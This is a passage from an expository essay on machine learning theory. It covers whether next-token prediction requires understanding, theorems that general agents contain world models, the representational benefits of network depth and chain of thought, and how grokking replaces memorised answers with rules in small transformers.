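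This conditional statement is hard to fault. Since the answer is new, the model can't have memorised it, and if the answer is complicated enough, luck can't explain the prediction either. But a network can achieve a low average loss on interviews with physicists without meeting the condition, because most of the words in a professor's answer are ordinary English or standard textbook phrases. It can predict these well while giving a low probability to the few words that carry the new idea. The network also has to commit to the first word of the answer after passing the question through a fixed number of layers, whereas the professor can think for as long as the student will wait.

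### A task with no human ceiling

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued against the assumption that a model trained on human text can become only as intelligent as the people who wrote it. His reason was that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors, as in "8,633, 89, 97". The writer only had to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to find 89. With 300-digit primes, a home computer could still produce the list in moments, but nobody has publicly factored a well-chosen product of two primes that large.

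A less artificial example is the results section of a scientific paper, which reports outcomes that the scientists themselves may not have been able to predict. A perfect predictor also has to know people well enough to foresee which mistakes they will make. An actor who could do this would reproduce a character's errors without being as error-prone as the character. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is harder than being a human.

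The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied under Yudkowsky's post that we can learn little about a system that does a task imperfectly from how hard the task is to do perfectly. In his example, two people play rock-paper-scissors, and one of them sees an encrypted message containing the other's next move. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in some sense is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player who ignores the message and chooses at random still wins a third of the time. If training produces a program that also wins a third of the time, the difficulty of perfect play is no reason to think the program is clever.

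Christiano also asked where a model's useful reasoning comes from. A model can predict how a news story will turn out either directly or by predicting what a person would write while thinking the question through step by step. If the step-by-step version gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people. A model might therefore learn the structure of human reasoning, which people often spell out in their writing, without discovering much on its own about the things they reason about.

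The researcher Jan Kulveit also replied, accepting Yudkowsky's conclusion but not the comparison behind it. Human brains, too, try to predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the whole internet. (Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same parallel.) For Kulveit, the main question is how a system with limited resources divides them among the things it could predict. Trying to predict lottery numbers doesn't make people better at it. A network would likewise gain little by devoting its capacity to factoring large numbers, because the same capacity would lower its loss more elsewhere.

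Chess is a more realistic test of the ceiling. A commenter called titotal argued that a model trained only on games between humans would learn to play like the best of them, but would lose badly to a program built to win, such as Stockfish. Tom Shlomi answered that records don't always follow the order of events. If each record names the winner before the moves, a model prompted with a win for White will favour moves that tend to lead to one. This raises play above the level of the data, though perhaps not by much. Suppose players choose a good move half the time and win 60% of those games, and otherwise choose a bad move and win 40%. The good move then appears in 60% of the games they won, so a perfect predictor prompted with a win would still choose the bad move 40% of the time.

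Reviewers were still arguing about *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in 2024 and later. One pointed out that being a human has no ceiling either, since more intelligent people do better at it. Another defended the post by reading it more narrowly, as claiming that a model that has reached human ability can still lower its loss by becoming more capable. The list of primes is enough to establish this narrower claim, but it doesn't establish whether any network will surpass human ability.

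### How well people predict text

People are poor at predicting the next token of a text, which casts doubt on Gwern's suggestion that a model which predicted text as well as a person would have to understand it. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people work through random passages from the web, guessing each token and then seeing the right answer. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, did better than all of them. Practice didn't help much, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

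Part of the gap may exist because people aren't used to guessing pieces of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. But it may also have shrunk because the filter removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

Models learn to assign probabilities to tokens, not just to pick the most likely one, so a second experiment estimated the probabilities that people assign. Nobody can give a probability to each of 50,000 tokens, so the players compared the true token with one alternative at a time. If somebody thinks the true token is twice as likely as one alternative and four times as likely as the only other one, its probability must be 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or 57%. A small version of GPT-2 generated the alternatives, and statistical weighting accounted for the thousands of tokens that the players never saw.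 People did worse than the small GPT-2 on this measure too. This evidence is weaker, because it covers only 120 passages and some players found the scoring hard to understand. The method also gives worse scores to people who misjudge how confident they should be, even if they know the language well.

There was little good evidence that humans predict text better than language models. A widely cited presentation had put human perplexity (2 raised to the loss in bits) at about 12 per word, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a study in which people rated how human some sentences looked. The figure came from fitting a curve to the ratings of sentences from weak models and extending it far beyond the data.

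These results undermine the claim that human-level loss implies understanding. The small models in the study beat people at prediction, but people are better than GPT-2 at writing coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and may need more factual knowledge than a person can hold. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model could beat people at prediction and still be poor at planning.

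A model can have a lower average loss than a person and still be worse at reasoning. Suppose that one token in a hundred takes reasoning, and that a person predicts it perfectly while a model has a loss of five bits on it. If the model's loss is a tenth of a bit lower than the person's on each of the other 99 tokens, because it knows more names and stock phrases, its total loss is 4.9 bits lower. A stricter version of Gwern's claim survives, since a model that did as well as a person on *every* string, including all the ones that take reasoning, would be hard to dismiss. But training minimises the average, so a low loss is no evidence that a model has met this stricter standard.

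Gwern doubted the pretraining thesis too, despite calling it logically impeccable. It resembled proofs that some universal algorithm can solve any problem, given a computer larger than the universe. *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists several ways in which it might have failed in practice:

- There might not be enough text in the world for the faint signal from logical reasoning to stand out from the noise.
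- Networks might have to be impossibly large before they could get past surface patterns.
- Abstract thought might need a different architecture.
- Training might go on absorbing facts for ever without reaching anything deeper.

GPT-3's performance changed Gwern's mind. The essay also offers the explanation that memorising takes up too much room once the data are varied enough, but this is a claim about how training proceeds and doesn't follow from the link between loss and compression.

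### What an agent's choices reveal

A language model outputs probabilities and is scored on them during training. An agent outputs only actions, so it might seem able to act well from good habits, without learning how its environment works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for a similar view in 1991, that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it.

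*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can reach a wide range of goals must have a world model, not just habits. A world model here is an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The proof applies to Markov processes with a finite number of states, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, with fixed probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.

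A goal can require several subgoals in a fixed order, and it can allow alternative ways to succeed. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest alternative. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to some depth *n*, the agent succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. If *δ* = 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 50% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

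The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that when a robot pushes a certain door, it opens with probability 0.7. The robot gets a goal with two alternatives: push the door ten times and have it open at most *r* times, or push it ten times and have it open more than *r* times. Its first action must indicate which alternative it is going for. After that it can't influence the result, so it should choose the more likely alternative. "More than six" has a 65% chance and "at most seven" has a 62% chance, so a perfect robot switches from "more than" to "at most" when *r* reaches 7. It would switch there only if the door's probability of opening lay between about 0.64 and 0.74, so an observer can work out this range from the robot's choices alone. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704.

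An imperfect robot may choose wrongly when the two alternatives are about equally likely. With *δ* = 0.5 and 100 pushes, it can go either way for any *r* from 68 to 71. The width of this uncertain zone depends on how much the number of openings varies by chance. The standard deviation is 4.6 for 100 pushes and 46 for 10,000, which is 4.6% of the pushes in the first case but only 0.46% in the second. This is why the error in the recovered probability shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the depth. The exact bound is

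|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))),

where *P̂* is the estimate that one can work out from the agent's choices. For *P* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.2, the error is at most 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible must have the probability right to within about 0.02 at the greater depth. Rare events are an exception. If *P* is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is 0.005, so an agent with *δ* = 0.2 could treat the event as impossible.

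The conclusion fails for agents that look only one step ahead. If a robot has one chance to get through a door, it needs to know which of two doors is more likely to open, but not whether the chances are 90% and 20% or 50% and 40%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices on all one-step goals put no limits on the probabilities.

This distinguishes their result from the good regulator theorem of 1970, which supposedly showed that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Under that theorem's assumptions, a good controller need only respond to each state in a fixed way, and it might respond to every state with the same action. A controller can therefore count as a model in the theorem's sense without being able to predict anything.

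Richens and colleagues also tested their method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell at about the predicted rate as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

The theorem shows that the agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that its choices carry enough information to reconstruct the environment's probabilities. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the agent uses those probabilities to plan. It also doesn't rule out an agent that looks up its actions in a table. A robot with a stored list of the right first action for every *r* would pass the test with the door, and the number 0.7 could be reconstructed from that list. In an environment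 with 20 states and five actions, the world model is itself a table of 2,000 numbers. The agent needs something more compact only when there are too many states and goals to list, and then the theorem relies on the same counting argument as multiplication does.

### Randomness and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both situations. For agents that act partly at random, the theorem requires a *δ* below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always has at least half of the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing. Below that limit, the error still shrinks as one over the square root of the depth, though the bound is looser.

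Cifuentes also found simpler bets that suffice for agents that don't act at random. For the door, the agent could choose between betting on several openings in a row and betting on a single failure. Three openings in a row have a 34% chance and four have a 24% chance, while one failure has a 30% chance. If the agent chooses three openings over one failure, but one failure over four openings, this shows that the door's probability of opening is between 0.68 and 0.72. With these bets, the agent has to be good at far fewer goals, and the error shrinks faster, at about the rate (log *n*)/*n*.

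Oddly, the extension to hidden states holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. After placing its bet, it can do no better than wander at random until it has made enough attempts, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. It only needs to know which bet is more likely to win. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in such an environment could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. The theorem might also fail if speed counted.

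Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, deals with hidden states by having the agent bet on what it will observe, and shows that betting well can require memory. Suppose a light will come on with probability 0.9 after one series of events and 0.1 after another, and both series end with the same observation. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way in both, so on average it wins half the time when it could have won 90% of the time. An agent that does better must remember something about what happened earlier. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told which task they face. Such an agent can rely only on its own history, so whatever it knows about its environment has to be in its memory.

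Nayebi also assumes a limit on the agent's average failure rate instead of competence on every goal. This is more realistic but weakens the conclusion, because the error bound now includes a term that is proportional to that rate and doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. For instance, if two things in the environment always change together, an agent can reach its goals without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know this if somebody changed one of them directly, and Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model.

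None of this shows that training will produce a capable agent. Richens and colleagues point out that, by their theorem, training an agent that can reach a wide range of goals is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. If the environment is too complex or there is too little data to learn such a model, no method can guarantee success on long tasks. The prediction argument is also conditional. A network that could predict the professor's new answer would have to be able to do physics, but that gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find such a network, or even to think that a network with a given number of layers could do the necessary computation.

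## What more layers make possible

A network with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output, can approximate any continuous function over a limited range if that layer is wide enough. A network with more layers can be far smaller because units in higher layers can use what the lower layers have computed, whereas a single hidden layer has to compute everything directly from the input.

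### Folding a line

An example in Telgarsky's *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) starts with three units that fold the line from 0 to 1 in half and stretch it back to its full length. A number *x* up to 1/2 becomes 2*x*, and a larger one becomes 2 − 2*x*. In the first layer, one unit outputs *x* and the other outputs *x* − 1/2, or zero if that is negative. The unit in the second layer doubles the first output and subtracts four times the second. For 0.7 that gives 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, and 0.3 also gives 0.6.

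Stacking copies of these three units repeats the fold, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4. On a graph against the original input, one fold gives a single peak, and each further fold doubles the number of peaks:

| Folds | Layers | Units | Inputs where the output peaks | Straight pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1/4, 3/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 | 8 |
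| 4 | 8 | 12 | 1/16, 3/16, and so on up to 15/16 | 16 |

Widening a layer doesn't have this effect. Adding two zigzags with *p* and *q* straight pieces gives at most *p* + *q* pieces, but feeding one into the other can give *p* × *q*. A deep network with 129 units can make 43 folds, which produce almost nine trillion pieces. Telgarsky's theorem implies that if a network with two layers of half a million units each had to classify that many evenly spaced points by whether the zigzag is at the top or the bottom, it would get at least a sixth of them wrong.

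*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extends the result to other kinds of units and to shallow networks with more layers. For example, a network with 54,008 layers and 81,012 units can compute a function that no network with 30 layers and a billion units can approximate closely.

Nobody builds networks with that many layers, but a single extra layer can matter too. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Eldan and Shamir (2015) compared two layers with three, counting the output as a layer. They used a function that depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A three-layer network can square each coordinate, add up the squares and apply the right curve to the total, and the number of units it needs grows only as a fixed power of the number of coordinates. In a two-layer network, each hidden unit's contribution varies in only one direction,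 and the number of units needed to build the function grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

These proofs use functions chosen to favor deep networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about Telgarsky's theorem, which covers only some explicit functions. Practical tasks don't require a zigzag with nine trillion pieces, so the theorems don't show that depth helps with photographs or text.

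### Why the world might suit deep networks

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argue in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) that physics may allow many useful functions to be described with unusually few parameters. For example, if the logarithm of the probability of a sound recording with a thousand air-pressure readings is quadratic in those readings, its formula has 501,501 coefficients. If each reading interacts directly only with its neighbours, about 2,000 remain. If the same rule also holds at every moment, three are enough.

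Savings like these help shallow networks too. Depth helps because natural processes, like deep networks, work in stages. A handful of cosmological numbers determine the density ripples in the early universe, which determine the pattern of the microwave background. That signal then picks up radio noise from our galaxy and from the satellite's receiver, and the final data set has about a trillion numbers. Lin and colleagues prove that one can work back one stage at a time and keep all the information the final data contain about the original numbers. A deep network could use a few of its layers for each stage.

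Squeezing such a network into fewer layers can be very expensive. Since (*u* + *v*)² − (*u* − *v*)² = 4*uv*, four units with a smoothly curved response can multiply two numbers as accurately as one likes. To multiply 32 numbers, a deep network can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the 16 results in pairs, and so on for five rounds. This takes 31 multiplications and 124 units, or about 4*n* units for *n* numbers. With one hidden layer, Lin and colleagues prove that the smallest possible number of units is 2ⁿ, which is 4,294,967,296 for 32 numbers. (If every number is 0 or 1, a single unit will do, because the product is 1 only when the sum is *n*.)

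The argument's weak point is its assumption that undoing each stage takes little computation, which Lin and colleagues call plausible but don't prove. Many ciphers also scramble a message in a series of simple stages, and nobody can feasibly reverse them without the key. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple law can produce complicated data when an observer can't see all the variables.

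Tomaso Poggio and colleagues offer a more general explanation that doesn't rely on physics. They call a function compositionally sparse if it can be built from smaller functions that each have only a few inputs, and the number of these smaller functions grows no faster than some power of the number of inputs to the whole function. *Position* (2025) proves that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has this property. The proof translates the program that calculates the function into a circuit whose gates are the smaller functions.

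Nearly every function anyone would want a network to compute is compositionally sparse, but this category is too broad to explain learning. It includes even strong pseudorandom generators, whose rules no feasible learner can find. The theorem also doesn't limit the number of layers, which may have to increase with the size of the input.

### What training can build

Eldan and Shamir point out that a network with one hidden layer and about one unit per bit can compute parity. The first unit outputs 1 if the input contains at least one 1, the second if it contains at least two, and so on. The output alternately adds and subtracts these values, so three 1s give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and four give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. So a lack of layers wasn't why Clark and Thornton's networks failed on unseen cases of four-bit parity.

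For some functions, depth makes learning easier as well as representation. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study functions of inputs that are each +1 or −1. With eight inputs, one of these functions is a weighted sum of

- *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄ + *x*₅*x*₆ + *x*₇*x*₈,
- *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ + *x*₅*x*₆*x*₇*x*₈, and
- *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆*x*₇*x*₈.

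One layer can learn the products of pairs, the next can combine the pairs into fours, the next can combine the fours into eights, and so on. With 1,024 inputs this takes 11 layers, and the data and time required grow only as a power of the number of inputs. If a network's units respond smoothly and its weights aren't too large, a fixed number of layers can't even approximate these functions once there are enough inputs.

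The product of all the inputs is parity in another notation. It is learnable here because the network can learn the shorter products on the way to it. But the proof doesn't cover ordinary gradient descent, because Ren and colleagues train one layer at a time and adjust one weight at a time.

### How far one pass can go

In that example the network gets deeper as the problem grows, which an ordinary language model can't do. A transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, however long the text. At each layer it can combine information from thousands of earlier tokens, so a longer text adds parallel computation but no consecutive steps.

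Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, build on their earlier proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates and a total number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), adding width or numerical precision doesn't take the transformer beyond TC⁰ unless the width grows faster than any power of the input's length.

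A standard test is to track the order of a row of five cards through a list of *n* instructions, each of which rearranges the cards. Researchers usually allow only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, a set known as A₅. The order of the instructions matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough. If a standard conjecture is true, no fixed-depth transformer can do this for every *n*. But the conjecture is unproved, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) still called strong lower bounds for TC⁰ a central open problem.

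For lists of limited length, a few layers go a long way. The network can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, as in the multiplication of 32 numbers, and halve the list in each round. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that 4 log₂ *n* + 5 layers are enough, with the logarithm rounded up. By this formula 32 layers can handle 64 instructions and 80 layers can handle 262,144. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

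The number of instructions a trained transformer can follow grows with depth at a similar rate. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of different sizes on 100 million A₅ sequences. According to the formulas they fitted to the results, a six-layer model could follow about 23 instructions, and every five extra layers roughly doubled that number. Doubling the width added only about seven instructions.

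What transformers can represent and what they learn don't always match this well. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested a different set of 60 operations, for which a shallow solution exists for lists of any length. On lists of 128 operations, their four-layer transformers gave the right answer a quarter of the time. The transformers had learned the part of the answer that depends on counting and, in effect, guessed the rest.

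### Writing down the steps

Chain of thought gives a transformer more consecutive steps. After each instruction, the model writes the current order of the cards and reads it back as input. Each step is then a lookup among 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of current order and next instruction, and a list of *n* instructions gets *n* passes through the layers instead of one.

Small transformers that He and colleagues trained to do this on A₅ were right every time on lists of up to 128 elements. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, accuracy fell to about one in 60, the rate for guessing. Filler gives a model more positions to compute in, but it doesn't carry results from one pass to the next.

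The chain also has to be long enough. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer stays inside TC⁰ if its chain grows only as log *n*. He and colleagues found that models did no better than guessing when they skipped any of the intermediate orders. That was probably a failure of training, because four-layer models without any chain could follow about 30 instructions in one pass when they were trained with corrections at every position.

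A model can also run the same layers several times before it writes anything. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that repeating a block of eight layers about log₂ *n* times is enough to follow *n* instructions, with the same weights for every *n*. A looped model can also determine whether a path connects two points on a map. The first round finds every pair of points at most two links apart, and each later round doubles that distance, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 points.

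This number of loops isn't enough for every problem. Finding the output of an arbitrary logic circuit may require evaluating the gates one after another, and under another standard conjecture, no shortcut reduces this to log *n* rounds. A network could evaluate the circuit gate by gate using a chain of thought as long as the circuit.

Current reasoning models rely heavily on their chains of thought. He and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Replacing the chain with filler lowered their accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the problems the models then missed require a chain, because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on them, and a model trained to reason in writing may do worse without a chain than a single pass allows.

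"Sufficiently deep" is therefore a condition on both layers and thinking steps. If inputs have a limited length, extra layers can replace steps, and only a few are needed when the problem can be split into pairs. If the number of consecutive steps has to grow with the problem, no fixed number of layers is enough, and the model needs a chain or a loop that grows too. It still needs enough layers to carry out each step in one pass. Meeting both conditions only makes a solution possible. When He and colleagues described the A₅ problem in words, as rotations of an object, Qwen3-32B could write out its reasoning but still got only 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight. With more than eight, it never got above 7.5%.

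## How a network moves from memorising to computing the rule

Once Clark and Thornton's networks had fitted twelve cases of parity, their error was zero and training had nothing left to correct. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that some networks keep learning after they have fitted every training case. These networks at first failed on most other cases, but much later they rather suddenly began to get those right too. This delayed jump is called grokking. It is the best-studied case of gradient descent replacing memorised answers with a rule, because the networks are small enough for researchers to read the rule out of the weights.

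### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113. The task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them, about 3,830. It had roughly 226,000 weights, more than enough to store that many answers. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 8 comes before 9. It soon got all the training pairs right, but needed about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the other pairs right.

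By then it was placing the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. On one of its circles, each number is 14/113 of a turn further round than the number before. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and whole turns drop out, which takes care of subtracting 113. For 100 + 20, the calculation goes like this:

1. The network turns each number into an angle. Since 100 × 14 = 1,400, which is 12 × 113 with 44 left over, 100 lies 44/113 of a turn round the circle, at 140.2°. In the same way, 20 lies at 54/113 of a turn, or 172.0°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.768 and 0.640 for 100, and −0.990 and 0.139 for 20.
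2. It adds the angles with the identities cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. These give 0.67 and −0.74, the cosine and sine of 312.2°, which is 98/113 of a turn.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and 312.2°. Since 7 × 14 = 98, the gap for 7 is zero and its score is 1, the maximum.

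One circle doesn't separate the answers well. On the circle with steps of 14 places, the number 15 lies only 1/113 of a turn from 7 and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places. The number 15 is almost opposite 7 on the circle with steps of 35. If all five circles count equally, 7 scores 5 in total and 15 scores 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by editing the network's outputs. Removing the contribution of any one of the five circles greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five circles lowered it by 70%.

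Similar networks can end up with a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some of them average the two points on the circle instead of adding the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 5 make 6, and so do 2 and 4. Both midpoints lie on the line through 3 and the centre. The midpoint of 8 and 10, which also make 6, lies on the same line, on the other side of the centre. To find the sum, the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the lines divide the circle into slices, and they call the angle-adding method the Clock.

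The Pizza algorithm fails when two numbers are opposite each other on a circle, since their midpoint is then the centre whatever they add up to. More circles help, because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 33% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91%. Small changes in a network's width, or in how much it relies on attention (the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens), can decide which algorithm it learns. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Even so, training seems able to find the regularity in the data without settling on any particular way of computing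 it.

### What happens before the jump

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for signs of it earlier in training. At each stage, they measured how well the network did with only the five circles, and how well it did on the training pairs without them.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised and did not use the circles. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually came to rely on the circles for the training pairs, although the loss on both training and test pairs hardly changed. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the network discarded its stored answers, and the test loss suddenly dropped. The network had learned the rule well before this drop, but the test loss had stayed high, presumably because the memorised part was still producing confident wrong answers for new pairs. A flat test loss is therefore poor evidence that a network has stopped learning.

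### Why a rule can displace a table

The usual explanation involves weight decay, a common training method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, it shrank each weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that didn't help lower the loss would halve about every 700 steps.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition between two mechanisms inside the network, one that stores answers in a table and one that computes them with a rule. Once all the training answers are right, the network can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which normally takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes weights down, so it favours whichever mechanism produces more confidence from the same amount of weight. A table needs more weight for each case it stores, but a rule needs the same amount however many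 cases it covers. If a table needed one unit of weight per case and a rule needed 1,000 units in total, the table would need less weight below 1,000 cases and the rule would need less above. This is the same comparison as the one between multiplication tables and programs, with weight in place of disk space.

The network learns the table first because it is quicker to learn. Storing a case lowers the loss immediately, whereas an angle is of little use until later parts of the network can add angles and read off the answer. Varma and colleagues simulated this by making the rule's strength the product of two numbers, one starting at zero and the other very small. Each number grows in proportion to the other, so progress is slow at first. The delay disappeared when they made the rule as quick to learn as the table, and the rule never replaced the table when it required more weight than the table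 did.

Varma and colleagues also tested two of the theory's predictions. If a network has learned the rule and then trains on fewer cases than the crossover point, it should go back to memorising. It did, and its test accuracy collapsed. Near the crossover point, the two mechanisms should be about equally strong, and one network there settled at 83% accuracy on unseen cases. These results would be hard to explain if grokking were just a matter of training for long enough.

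### Simplicity bias

Training's tendency to produce an efficient rule rather than an inefficient table is an example of simplicity bias, a kind of inductive bias towards simple functions over complicated ones.

In theory, making the weights of some networks as small as possible is nearly the same as finding the shortest program for the function they compute. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) considers transformers that run the same layers in a loop and store their weights with limited precision. For these networks, if the shortest program for a function has *K* bits, the smallest possible weight norm (a measure of the total size of the weights) is close to *K*/log₂ *K* in suitable units when *K* is large, or about 50,000 for a program of a million bits.

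But this is true only of the best possible weights, and training may never reach them, just as it can't feasibly find the seed of a strong pseudorandom generator. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises a further objection. Classical theory proves that a learner restricted to a small class of rules will do well on new cases, and Baum's bound for short programs is one such result. Recent explanations of deep learning instead rely on the simplicity of the individual trained network, generally without a comparable proof that this simplicity makes it right about new cases.

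Simplicity can also favour the wrong rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) model a learner in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that minimises the number of bits needed to describe its rule plus the number needed to correct the rule's predictions. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and half a bit per case to correct, while the real rule takes 1,100 bits to describe and needs no correction. The learner will favour the shortcut until there are 2,000 cases.

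Marty and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, which networks had to sort into low and high numbers. The colour of the digit was an easy but unreliable clue. With more data, networks moved from colour to shape, as the theory predicts. But some pictures also had watermarks, which helped to predict the answer if the network memorised many different patterns. In that case, more data moved networks away from shape and towards the watermarks, which would be useless on pictures from other sources. More data gets rid of a shortcut only if the real rule predicts the training data better.

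### How large and how long

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured when the change happens in 384 configurations of small networks. They learned either addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97, from between 30% and 97% of all the pairs. The number of steps before a network got 95% of unseen cases right fell roughly as *D*^−2.04, where *D* is the share of pairs used for training, but only as *H*^−0.27, where *H* is the network's width. The full formula gives these effects:

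| Change | How much sooner the network generalises |
|---|---|
| Twice the training data | 4.1 times |
| Twice the weight decay | 1.6 times |
| Twice the learning rate (step size) | 1.4 times |
| Twice the width | 1.2 times |

Doubling the width also makes each step take about four times as much computation, so the wider network uses more than three times as much in total to learn the rule. Doubling the data doubles the computation per step but cuts the number of steps to a quarter, which halves the total. In these experiments, a network that was already large enough gained little from being larger, and how long it had to train depended mainly on the data and the training settings.

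The formula explains 73% of the variation and comes from networks of only three widths. Its strong dependence on data may also be specific to finite tables, because nobody can double the share of all possible sentences in a language model's training data from 30% to 60%.

Of Kataria's 356 completed runs, 59 had not generalised after 150,000 steps. Nearly all the networks with a weight decay of at least 1 generalised, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below a critical level of weight decay, a network will stay in its memorised state however long it trains. The boundary can't be strict, since some networks well below it did generalise, and a run that ends at 150,000 steps can't show whether the network would have generalised later.

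Network size matters more for whether generalisation is delayed at all. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on half of all the pairs in modular division. The smallest networks learned neither the training cases nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones got new cases right as soon as they had learned the training cases, and even larger ones memorised first and generalised later.

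Many of Song and Ye's networks found the rule without a delay even though they had more than enough room to store the training cases. Song and Ye estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per weight, so around 55,000 weights would be enough for half the division table modulo 113. To explain why there was no delay, they measured how long each network took to memorise an equal amount of random data, which has no rule, and compared that with how long it took to generalise on division. Both times fell as networks got larger, but memorising time fell faster. Delays began near the size at which memorising became faster than generalising, although on average this size was about a third smaller than predicted.

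A larger network may therefore memorise first and still learn the rule sooner than a small one. By Song and Ye's formula, doubling the number of weights roughly halves the time needed to generalise. This is a much stronger effect than Kataria found. The two studies used different architectures and ranges of network size, so it isn't clear how much size helps, even on modular arithmetic.

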